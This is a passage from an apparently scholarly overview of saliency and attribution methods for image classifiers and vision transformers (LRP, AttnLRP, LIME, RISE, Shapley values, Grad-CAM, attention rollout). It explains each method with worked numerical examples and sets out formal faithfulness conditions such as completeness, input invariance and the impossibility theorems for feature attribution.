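| Where to look for the root | Root point (a, b) | Share of a | Share of b | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale both inputs down | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 | Basic rule |
| Lower only inputs with positive weights | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0 | Positive-only rule |
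| Go to the nearest root | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 | Shares proportional to squared weights |

Deep Taylor decomposition therefore explains where the rules come from, but it requires choosing a root point instead of a rule. This is some progress, because there can be reasons to prefer one root point to another. For example, if 1 stands for white, the point (0.6, 1.2) is not a possible image because it contains a pixel brighter than white. The paper includes another rule for inputs with upper and lower limits.

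Pixel values have upper and lower limits, while ReLU outputs are never negative but have no upper limit. A root point that suits one layer may therefore be impossible in another, which is one reason to use different rules at different depths.

Ancona and colleagues raise a more basic objection to deep Taylor decomposition, which assumes that the image contains no evidence against the class and so produces only positive maps. In their experiments, hiding pixels with negative attributions raised the class score, which suggests that images do contain such evidence.

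Other combinations of rules come from trial and error. For a network that classifies DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues got less noisy results with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. They suspect that when a convolutional neuron doesn't fire, its input is only noise, but RevealCancel may still assign relevance to that noise. On MNIST, though, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in any of the layers they tried made the results worse.

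### Extending relevance to transformers

A transformer computes its attention weights by comparing patches with one another and applying softmax to the results. It also uses layer normalisation, which repeatedly rescales its activations to a standard size. The standard LRP rules assume weighted sums followed by simple functions of one input, so they suit these operations poorly.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and layer normalisation as the main sources of unreliable explanations. To fix the problem with attention, it treated the attention weights as constants. Relevance then flows back through the information that the patches exchange, but not through the comparisons that set the weights.

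Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send relevance through the comparisons as well, using a separate rule for each operation:

- For a product of an attention weight and a value, each factor gets half the relevance. If a weight of 0.6 multiplies a value of 5 to give 3, each gets 1.5. Applying the epsilon rule to both factors would give each of them 3 and double the total.
- For softmax, the rule uses a straight-line approximation at the actual input: Rᵢ = xᵢ(Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′), where sᵢ is the softmax output and R′ is the relevance arriving from above. A constant left over from the approximation absorbs part of the relevance.
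- Layer normalisation passes relevance back unchanged.

By design, the softmax rule does not strictly conserve relevance. Softmax produces positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues argue that the inputs should not receive all the relevance. When they tried two earlier rules that do enforce conservation on a language model, relevance values reached about ±10¹⁵ and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

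The epsilon rule gave noisy maps for vision transformers, so Achtibat and colleagues use the gamma rule in the convolutional and linear layers outside attention. The gamma rule lies between the basic rule and the positive-only rule. For a neuron with a positive total input, it shares relevance in proportion to zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺, so a larger γ gives more weight to positive contributions. With γ = 1, the rule assigns relevance of about 3.3 to a and about 1.7 to b in the two-neuron network.

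They tested the maps on ImageNet with the vision transformer ViT-B-16. Patches are ranked by relevance, and the score below compares the effect of altering the lowest-ranked patches first with that of altering the highest-ranked first. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random map | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| Constant attention weights, epsilon rule | 2.53 |
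| Constant attention weights, gamma rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, gamma rule | 6.19 |

Nearly all of the improvement over the 2022 method comes from the gamma rule. The new treatment of attention adds only 0.13, and Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping softmax in ordinary vision transformers when speed matters. The attention rules seem to matter more in language models. In classifying film reviews, they raised the score from 1.72 to 2.50 without the gamma rule.

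AttnLRP is now a standard reference point, but later work has found gaps in it. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that LRP methods for transformers ignored positional encoding, the numbers that represent each patch or word's position. They therefore lose the relevance that belongs to position, which violates conservation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines where relevance differs from the effect of removing inputs one at a time.

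Splitting relevance equally among the factors of a product can also make the map depend on how someone wrote the program. If a network multiplies three numbers in one step, each gets a third of the relevance. If it multiplies the first two and then multiplies the result by the third, the first two get a quarter each and the third gets half, even though the final product is the same.

The name LRP can be ambiguous. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of the 2022 method applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the layers between them. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to remove the need to adapt LRP to each new network by following the graph of operations that the software records during the forward pass.

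### Does a decomposition explain the decision?

Bach and colleagues rejected gradients for two reasons. The slope of the score at an image has no direct connection with the score's value there, and it may point towards a nearby peak or dip in the score instead of the decision boundary, where the classifier is undecided. They wanted to explain what separates an image from that undecided state, which they took to be a score of zero. Samek and colleagues add that LRP keeps evidence both for and against the class. In their test, LRP maps were better than gradient maps at identifying the regions that lowered the score when altered.

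This is a good argument against using the plain gradient to explain a decision, but a weaker one for the basic rule, which in a ReLU network multiplies those same slopes by the pixel values. Some recent work treats the methods as closely related. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes a version of AttnLRP as the input times a modified gradient and uses the result as a proxy for the size of the gradient. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, go further and class both LRP and DeepLIFT as measures of sensitivity to small changes. That seems wrong for DeepLIFT, which gives x full credit in the saturation example even though a small change to x has no effect.

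A score of zero is also a doubtful choice for the undecided state when there are many classes. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that such a classifier only needs the correct class to score highest, so it may be undecided at a positive score. If "3" scores 5 and "8" scores 4.9, dividing the 5 among the pixels doesn't explain why "3" scored higher. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting each pixel's average contribution across all classes as a partial remedy.

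A further objection, which has some truth to it, is that researchers chose the rules partly for how the maps look. Bach and colleagues left the choice of rule to the user and wrote that it was unclear how to judge a heatmap beyond looking at it, although they proposed a pixel-flipping test as a start. Achtibat and colleagues applied the gamma rule to vision transformers but not to language models, because only the vision transformers' maps were visibly noisy. As with SmoothGrad, cleaning up a map might remove something the network responds to.

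The gamma rule has some support, because it more than doubled the score on a test that ignores how heatmaps look. Samek and colleagues' comparison is also somewhat reassuring, because they took their parameters from the earlier paper without optimising them. But Achtibat and colleagues say that γ has to be tuned for each model and dataset. Conservation can't be used to choose its value. In the two-neuron network, raising γ from zero moves b's share of the score from one fifth towards two fifths, but the total is always 5.

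## Heatmaps from hidden regions, feature maps and attention

Gradients and relevance propagation both work backwards from the score to individual pixels. A more direct approach is to hide part of the image, run the classifier again and see how the output changes. Another approach is to stop at a late layer, where the network holds a small grid of values, and stretch that grid over the image. Both usually highlight regions rather than single pixels.

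### Covering one region at a time

Occlusion is the simplest of these methods. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph, ran the classifier at each position and recorded the probability of the correct class. Plotting these probabilities by position gives a heatmap in which low values mark important places. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball".

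The number of runs depends on the step size. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) moved a 64 by 64 square 8 pixels at a time over a 224 by 224 image. If the square stays inside the image, it has 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs in total.

Occlusion can miss redundant evidence. If a dog's head and body are each enough to identify it, covering either one changes little, and both look unimportant. Because the map records probabilities, it can also reflect evidence for other classes, such as a cat beside the dog.

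### Hiding random combinations

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which hides several regions at once. LIME cuts the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the image, greys out a random set of superpixels in each, and runs the classifier on all of them. Finally, it fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from the superpixels left visible:

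g(z) = w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is grey. The fit minimises the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² over the copies. Here f(z) is the classifier's output and π(z) is a weight that gives more influence to copies close to the original. Every pixel in superpixel i then gets the value wᵢ, and LIME sets all but a few of these values to zero to keep the explanation short.

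With 50 superpixels there are 2⁵⁰ possible copies, about 10¹⁵, so LIME has to sample them. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the software's defaults as 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network.

They also acknowledged that the method cannot explain some behaviour. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of superpixels can explain the label, because the evidence is the tint of the whole image. How the software divides the image into superpixels is another concern, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares several ways of doing this for scanned documents.

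Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, RISE, does without superpixels. It draws a random 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. Multiplying the image by this mask fades the hidden parts to black. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. The value of pixel p is

S(p) = (1 / (N · E[M])) Σₖ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) Mₖ(p),

where N is the number of masks, Mₖ(p) is the fraction of the pixel's brightness that mask k keeps, E[M] is the average of that fraction, and f(x ⊙ Mₖ) is the class probability for the masked image.

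*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, if we ignore partly dimmed pixels, this is the mean output over the runs in which the pixel was visible. An irrelevant pixel therefore gets roughly the average output instead of zero, so only the differences within a map are informative. In one photograph of sheep, the network also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

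Whatever replaces the hidden part acts as a baseline. RISE fills it with black, so it misses the open left side of a handwritten 3, as gradient times input does. The drawback of grey patches is that they look like nothing in the training photographs. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* instead fills the gaps with content from a generative model.

### Shapley values

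Suppose an image has two regions, a dog's head and its body. The score for "dog" is 0 with both hidden, 6 with only the head visible, 4 with only the body visible and 8 with both visible. Occlusion gives the head 8 − 4 = 4 and the body 8 − 6 = 2, which leaves 2 of the 8 points unassigned. Revealing each region alone gives the head 6 and the body 4, which add up to 10, 2 more than the full score.

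Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, settle this by revealing the regions in every possible order and averaging what each one adds.

| Order | Added by the head | Added by the body |
|---|---|---|
| Head first | 6 | 2 |
| Body first | 4 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 3 |

The averages add up to 8. The same calculation gives 1/2 to each white pixel in ReLU(a + b − 1). If RISE hid each region half the time, it would give the head 7 and the body 6, because those are the mean scores when each is visible.

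Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score for every possible set of visible regions. There are four such sets for two regions, about 10⁵⁹ for 196 regions, and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Programs such as SHAP therefore estimate the values from a sample of sets. One simple method is to reveal the regions one by one in many random orders and average the change in score that each region produces. A single order of 196 regions takes nearly 200 runs of the classifier, and a stable average needs many orders.

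### Searching for the best mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for one good mask instead of averaging over random ones. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class probability collapse. It minimises

λ Σₚ (1 − m(p)) + f(x, m),

where m(p) is 1 for a pixel left alone and 0 for one fully deleted, f(x, m) is the probability after deletion, and λ sets the price of deleting more of the image. Their "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that keeps the probability high. The two can disagree. If either of a dog's ears is enough to identify it, the preservation game keeps one ear, while the deletion game has to remove both.

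Fong and Vedaldi tried replacing deleted pixels with a constant colour, noise or a blurred version of the image, and mostly used blur. They adjusted a 28 by 28 mask by gradient descent for 300 iterations. This takes fewer runs of the network than RISE, but each run includes a backward pass, so the method needs access to the network's gradients.

An unrestricted search can find masks that fool the network without hiding the evidence. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole untouched and put sharp shapes in the sky. To reduce this problem, they make the mask smooth and shift it slightly at random during the search.

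The choice of λ is also arbitrary, because area and probability have no common unit. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the area instead and find the mask of that size with the highest class score. They repeat the search for areas from 5 to 80 per cent of the image, with 1,600 iterations each, and choose the smallest area whose mask scores at least as high as the full image.

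SEAMS, the 2026 method of Trędowicz and colleagues, also looks for a small region that is enough to preserve the output. It minimises the squared difference between the network's outputs for the original and masked images, plus a penalty on the visible area. A mixture of distorted and heavily blurred copies of the image fills the hidden part. In their main comparison, each image took about 6,000 model runs.

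The mask depends on the network and on the output to be preserved, which can be a class probability or the network's internal summary of the image. Masks for a vision transformer and a convolutional network had a correlation of only about 0.3, compared with about 0.85 for repeated searches on the same network. The two networks may well use different evidence, although they may also react differently to the filler. Trędowicz and colleagues warn that a mask is sufficient only in combination with the filler. Even when a region is sufficient, the hidden part might also have been enough on its own.

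### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

A feature map is the grid of outputs that one filter produces as it slides across a convolutional layer's input. Grad-CAM, which dates from 2017, adds up the feature maps of a late layer, weighted by their importance to the chosen class. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, restate the formula:

αₖ = (1/N) Σₚ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)
L(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(p)),

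where S is the class score, Aₖ(p) is the value of feature map k in cell p, and N is the number of cells. The first line averages the gradient over each feature map to get one weight for it. The second takes the weighted sum in every cell and sets negative results to zero, so evidence against the class disappears. The whole calculation needs one forward and one backward pass.

The map has only one value per grid cell, so it can be coarse. A vision transformer, for example, commonly cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes a 14 by 14 grid. A map built from these patches has 196 values for 50,176 pixels. Software stretches the grid over the image and blends neighbouring values, which produces smooth blobs but adds no information.

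In the brain scans that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used, pituitary tumours covered 1.4 per cent of the image on average, less than one cell of the 8 by 8 grid. Grad-CAM's highest value fell inside the tumour in 1.3 per cent of the scans with pituitary tumours. The classifier might have used tissue outside the tumour, but the grid is too coarse to tell whether it did.

Averaging the gradient loses further detail. Suppose a feature map has the value 2 in each of two cells, with gradients of 4 and 0. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a weight of 2, so both cells get 4, although a small change in the second cell would not affect the score. HiResCAM, a successor, multiplies each value by its own gradient and gives the cells 8 and 0. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map in turn and uses the change in score as that map's weight. This needs no gradients but requires one run of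 the classifier per feature map.

SVD-Fusion CAM lies between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. It takes the table of gradients, with a row for each cell and a column for each feature map, splits it into simple patterns and keeps the strongest one to three. For a given number of patterns, this minimises a bound on the error in predicting how small changes to the feature maps would alter the class score. The method then combines the coarse late layer with a finer, earlier one. For pituitary tumours, adding a 30 by 30 grid raised the share of scans whose heatmap peaked inside the tumour from 7.3 to 27.7 per cent.

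This large gain in locating tumours is weaker evidence of faithfulness. HiResCAM keeps every pattern and so has no error of this kind, yet it located the tumours less well. A closer match to the gradient therefore can't explain the improvement. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also chose the layers and the number of patterns by how well the maps located objects in a separate set of images. On the brain scans, HiResCAM did better on the deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first.

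### Attention maps and the choice of class

A vision transformer processes an extra list of numbers, the class token, along with the patches, and its final classifier uses only this token. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, write the attention update as a sum over patches of each patch's transformed content multiplied by an attention weight. A raw attention map shows the class token's weights, usually from the last layer, on the 14 by 14 grid of patches. A patch with a high weight may still have little influence on the score, because its content may be irrelevant to the class.

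By the last layer, each patch's list also contains information from other patches. Attention rollout accounts for this by multiplying the attention weights across all the layers. Suppose the class token gives weights of 0.8 to patch 1 and 0.2 to patch 2, but in the layer before, three quarters of patch 1's content came from patch 2, while all of patch 2's content came from itself. Patch 1 then gets 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and patch 2 gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, which reverses their order in the raw map. The full method also adds each token's own content from the previous layer, to account for the skip connections.

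Raw attention and plain rollout don't involve a class, so for a photograph of a dog and a cat, they give the same map for "dog" as for "cat". These class-agnostic maps may show where the network gathers information, but they can't show why it chose one label over another. Occlusion, LIME, RISE and Grad-CAM give class-specific maps because they start from the output for a chosen class. Eigen-CAM resembles Grad-CAM, but its maps are class-agnostic because it combines feature maps without using the class score.

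Gradients can make attention maps class-specific. A common method multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and averages the results or combines them by rollout. For example, a dog's patch might have a weight of 0.6 and a cat's patch 0.3. If the derivatives for "dog" are 2 and −1, the patches get values of 1.2 and 0 in the "dog" map. If the derivatives for "cat" are −1 and 4, they get 0 and 1.2 in the "cat" map. LeGrad, a comparison method in *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026), uses the derivatives without the attention weights.

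Jeanneret and colleagues consider attention maps insufficient as explanations and change the network instead. Their transformer keeps patches from mixing, which makes the class score a sum of separate patch contributions but reduces accuracy.

### Training a network to draw the map

Schinagl and colleagues' own method, AHA, trains a second network to produce heatmaps for a given classifier. The training optimises two common test scores. The deletion score is the average class probability as pixels are removed from the image, starting with the highest-ranked, and should be low. The insertion score is the average class probability as pixels are added to a blank or blurred image in the same order, and should be high. Both scores depend on sorting the pixels, and sorting has no useful gradient, so the training uses a smooth approximation of it and ranks square regions instead of single pixels.

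Training for one vision transformer took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. After that, each map took 0.016 seconds, compared with 13.6 seconds for an earlier method that optimises the same scores separately for every image. The new maps also have a value for every pixel, so they avoid the 14 by 14 grid.

Good deletion and insertion scores on new images show that the training worked, but they can't independently show that the maps are faithful. Schinagl and colleagues therefore ran other tests. AHA came first on one that fills removed pixels with estimates from their surroundings, though that test still rewards much the same kind of ranking. AHA's maps also matched object outlines well, which is better evidence that they are plausible than that they show what the classifier uses.

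A more independent check used a classifier retrained with a small white circle in every training photograph of sunglasses. AHA had learned from the original classifier, and its first maps highlighted ordinary features of the photographs. The maps highlighted the circle only after AHA was trained for a few more steps on each image, using the retrained classifier. Without those optional steps, a user would have got a sharp, plausible map that missed the shortcut.

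## Formal conditions on a faithful attribution

When a heatmap does badly in a test, the fault may lie with the attribution method, the classifier, or the altered images that the test feeds to the classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that reliably told these apart, so they wrote down properties, which they called axioms, that any attribution method ought to have, and checked methods against them on paper. Other researchers have since added more conditions. Breaking one of these conditions can be good evidence against a method, but a method can meet several and still mislead its users.

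### Completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance

Completeness requires attributions to add up to the change in the classifier's output from the baseline to the image. The plain gradient does not satisfy this condition. For the three-pixel classifier f = 2a − b + 3c, the gradient is (2, −1, 3), which adds up to 4, but the output for the image (1, 1, 0) is only 1 higher than for a black image.

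The sensitivity axiom has a confusing name, because it is not about rates of change. If an image and a baseline differ in one pixel and get different outputs, that pixel must get a nonzero attribution. A companion axiom, sometimes called dummy, covers the opposite case: a pixel that the function ignores must get zero. The plain gradient breaks the sensitivity axiom in the saturation example, where it gives x nothing at x = 2. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution break it on this network:

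f(p, q) = ReLU(ReLU(p) − 1 − ReLU(q)).

With p = 3, raising q from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. But the signal passed back to q's ReLU is negative, so both methods block it and give q an attribution of zero.

Implementation invariance requires two networks with the same output for every input to get the same attributions. Compare f with

g(p, q) = ReLU(ReLU(p − 1) − ReLU(q)).

The only difference is that g subtracts the 1 before p's ReLU instead of after it. If p is at least 1, this makes no difference, and if p is smaller, both networks output 0. The two are therefore the same function. At (3, 1) the output is 1, and with a baseline of (0, 0) the methods give p and q these attributions:

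| Method | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

In f, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves everything it passes back. In g, the outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves nothing there. Gradients avoid this problem because the chain rule gives the same derivative however someone divides a function into steps. DeepLIFT uses ratios of finite changes, which don't generally follow the chain rule when several inputs change at once.

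Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP breaks the axiom too. It does if biases get no relevance, and its results then match DeepLIFT's. If each bias keeps its share, the basic rule is the same as gradient times input and gives (3, −1) for both networks.

If faithfulness concerns what the output depends on, implementation invariance is hard to reject, since f and g depend on p and q in exactly the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues add that training might produce either version depending on its random starting weights, and that an explanation shouldn't vary with those weights. Someone who wanted to study a network's internal workings might reasonably disagree.

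The axioms rule out many methods but don't single out one. Linearity requires the map for a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their maps. Adding it leaves only methods that add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the image, or average over several such paths. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both qualify, but they can disagree. For a score equal to the smaller of two pixel values, 3 and 2, integrated gradients gives (0, 2) and Shapley values give (1, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case and call the choice "somewhat subjective". Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) accept such axioms as sanity checks in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, but object that the axioms don't define a correct attribution.

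### Recoding the pixels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, proposed a further condition, input invariance, which requires that the heatmap stay the same when a change in how the images are coded does not affect the model.

Take the three-pixel classifier again and subtract 1 from every pixel, so that black is −1 and white is 0. To compensate, add a bias of 4:

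f = 2a − b + 3c + 4.

The image (1, 1, 0) becomes (0, 0, −1), and its score is still −3 + 4 = 1. Every other image also keeps its score. The attributions are as follows:

| Method | Black is 0, white is 1 | Black is −1, white is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (2, −1, 3) | (2, −1, 3) |
| Gradient times input | (2, −1, 0) | (0, 0, −3) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | (2, −1, 0) | (0, 0, −3) |
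| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |

After the data are shifted, gradient times input assigns all the attribution to the one pixel that had none before. A baseline that shifts with the data restores the original attribution.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the same test on MNIST. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons on digits coded from 0 to 1, then made a second network for digits coded from −1 to 0 by changing only the first layer's biases. Both networks were 98.3 per cent accurate and gave the same output for every digit. The maps from the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients with a black baseline were also the same for both networks. Those from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros differed. SmoothGrad's maps differed only when those of the method it averaged did.

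Integrated gradients with a black baseline failed under a less uniform shift. Kindermans and colleagues made a faint pattern from a drawing of a cat, added it to every digit, and again adjusted the biases to cancel it. The predictions did not change, but the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline showed a cat. PatternAttribution, a form of deep Taylor decomposition that computes its reference point from correlations in the data, was the only attribution method that passed.

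Sundararajan and colleagues' advice on baselines, which predates this experiment, suggests a reply. They wanted a baseline to score near zero and to contain no signal. A near-zero score alone isn't enough, because a tiny, carefully chosen change to a photograph of a microscope can make it score zero for "elephant", and the map could then pick up artefacts from that photograph. By this standard, a baseline of zeros in the second coding is a poor choice, because it is an all-white image, which scores 4. The answer (0, 0, −3) is correct relative to white, since blackening pixel c lowers that score by 3.

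The same reply works for the cat. The black baseline in that test was a uniform image at the lowest pixel value. Once the pattern is in every image, an empty image contains it too and is no longer uniform. With that image as the baseline, the shift cancels and integrated gradients gives its original map.

I find no fault in this defence for MNIST, where everyone can agree on what an empty image looks like.

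The case for a black baseline is weaker for photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that an image of random noise also contains no objects. They prefer black partly because it may give cleaner heatmaps, a reason that concerns plausibility. Kindermans and colleagues got visibly different heatmaps for ImageNet photographs when they used the same method with different baselines.

### A pixel that only cancels noise

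A suppressor is an input that carries no information about the class but helps the classifier by cancelling noise in another input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with two inputs, which could be two pixels:

p = z + η
q = η
score = p − q = z.

Here z is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and η is noise, such as the brightness of the lighting. Pixel q records only the lighting, so it gives no information about the class. Pixel p alone is unreliable. In bright light (η = 3), an image of the −1 class has p = 2, while in dim light (η = 0), an image of the 1 class has p = 1. Subtracting q from p removes the lighting and leaves z, so the classifier is always right.

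For an image of class 1 in bright light, p is 4 and q is 3. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros both give (4, −3). The heatmap would show q in strong blue, as evidence against the class, although q would be 3 whatever the image's class.

Wilming and colleagues also analysed a more general case, in which the noise in the two inputs is correlated but not identical. The best linear classifier then gives q a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ for every unit of weight on p, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in p and q. If p is much noisier than q, the suppressor can get more than twice the weight of the informative input. They found that gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all attribute importance to the suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found similar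 behaviour in a benchmark. Haufe and colleagues suggest that in photographs, the weather or an object partly hiding the main one could act as a suppressor.

Highlighting q is faithful in the sense that the output depends on it. Raising q by 1 in the stored image lowers the score by 1, and a map that left q blank would mislead anyone trying to predict the effect of that edit. But if someone retakes the photograph in brighter light, p and q rise together and the score stays the same. Across real images, the score is statistically independent of q. Haufe and colleagues therefore question what it means for a model to "use" such a feature.

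They propose that a nonzero attribution should imply a statistical association between that feature and the class, because people read heatmaps this way. A doctor who sees a highlight on tissue unrelated to the disease may reject a good classifier. A hiring model may put weight on an applicant's sex only to remove its influence on some other input, but an auditor who saw the attribution might conclude that the model bases its decisions on sex.

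The Pattern method meets this condition for the two-pixel classifier. It replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output, which is 1 for p and 0 for q if the classes are equally common. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear models. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a linear approximation around one image, as LIME does, and then measures how each input varies with the approximation's output across similar training images. This requires the training data and enough images similar to the one being explained.

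Requiring an attributed pixel to be associated with the class is a problem because some pixels matter only in combination. Suppose the class depends on whether two pixels match, and each is black or white equally often, independently of the other. Neither pixel is associated with the class on its own, so both would have to get zero, even though together they determine it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the general point that interactions can create information that no single variable carries. This seems a serious objection to using the condition to define faithfulness, though it may still be useful as a warning to readers.

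In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think that whether an attribution should preserve correlations between features depends on what the attribution is for. They compared two versions of Shapley values, one that breaks these correlations when it hides features and one that preserves them. For a model that predicted loan defaults, they reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk fell much further with rankings from the version that breaks correlations. In a simulated search for the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a drug response, the version that preserves correlations found more of the right genes.

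That second version can break the dummy axiom. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and the second version gave credit to body mass index, which the model had never received. They conclude that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. On that view, a heatmap should highlight q, but it is a mistake to infer from this that q distinguishes the classes.

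### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can learn from an attribution about how the model behaves near an image, such as whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. They prove that for a large group of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, using the attribution to answer such questions may be no better than guessing at random.

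One pixel is enough to see why. Suppose its value is 0.5, the baseline is 0, and three models all output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image:

- Model A rises steadily, with f(x) = 2x.
- Model B climbs to 2 at x = 0.25 and then falls, passing 1 at x = 0.5.
- Model C climbs to 1 at x = 0.25 and stays there.

A complete method has to give the pixel an attribution of 1 in all three models, even though a slight brightening of the pixel raises the score in A, lowers it in B and has no effect in C. The attribution therefore can't be used to tell the models apart.

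The theorem extends this to images with many pixels. It covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means, more narrowly than before, that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel's attribution must be what it would get from its own function alone. The proof can then use models that depend on only one pixel, and completeness determines that pixel's attribution as in the example.

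The first assumption is that the pixel has room to vary around its current value and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the set of possible models contains functions that behave in either of the two ways near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption.

Now take any rule that looks only at the attribution and decides between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let s₀ and s₁ be the lowest probabilities, over all models with each behaviour, that the rule decides correctly. Then

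s₀ + s₁ ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no rule can guarantee a better result. A positive attribution doesn't imply that brightening the pixel would raise the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the score is insensitive to the pixel. People do draw such conclusions, as in a study of clinical trials, quoted by Bilodeau and colleagues, that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured outcome.

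The theorem shows that inferring a sensitivity from a contribution can fail, not that integrated gradients or SHAP computes contributions wrongly. In all three models, the pixel did add 1 relative to the baseline. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always gives the correct answer to this kind of question for small enough changes.

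The guarantee also concerns the worst case, and heatmaps might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on ten networks for each of several datasets, including MNIST and two other image collections. They changed single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range and recorded whether the output rose or fell and how much it varied. On the image datasets, integrated gradients and SHAP predicted the results about as well as random guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better, and the theorem can't explain the gradient's failure. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against heatmaps in general than for the theorem.

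Their alternative is to run the model on many altered copies of the image and observe how the output changes. Suppose we want to know whether ten pixels, perhaps those of a watermark, affect the output by more than 1 per cent when their values change by 5 per cent. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect the effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false positives. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method could not produce a whole heatmap.

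### Different questions need different maps

It may be better to define faithfulness for a stated purpose. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this for language models by specifying a set of changes to the input and a tolerance. An attribution is faithful if it predicts the effects of those changes within the tolerance, and if the model's training covered inputs with such changes. The training requirement matters in the suppressor example because editing q alone produces a combination of pixels that never occurs in the data, where images always score 1 or −1, while changing the lighting produces ordinary images.

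The purpose of an explanation also depends on which classes the user has in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts users' questions along two axes. The reference frame is either pointwise ("why husky?") or contrastive ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The granularity is either a single class or a group of classes ("why dog?"). An existing method can answer any of these questions if it explains the right combination of class scores.

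Suppose d stands for features that all dogs share and h for a husky's markings, both equal to 1 in the image, and the scores are

husky = 3d + 2h
shih-tzu = 3d − h.

With a baseline of zeros, the attributions are:

| Question | Score to explain | Shared dog features (d) | Husky markings (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | husky | 3 | 2 |
| Why dog? | husky + shih-tzu | 6 | 1 |
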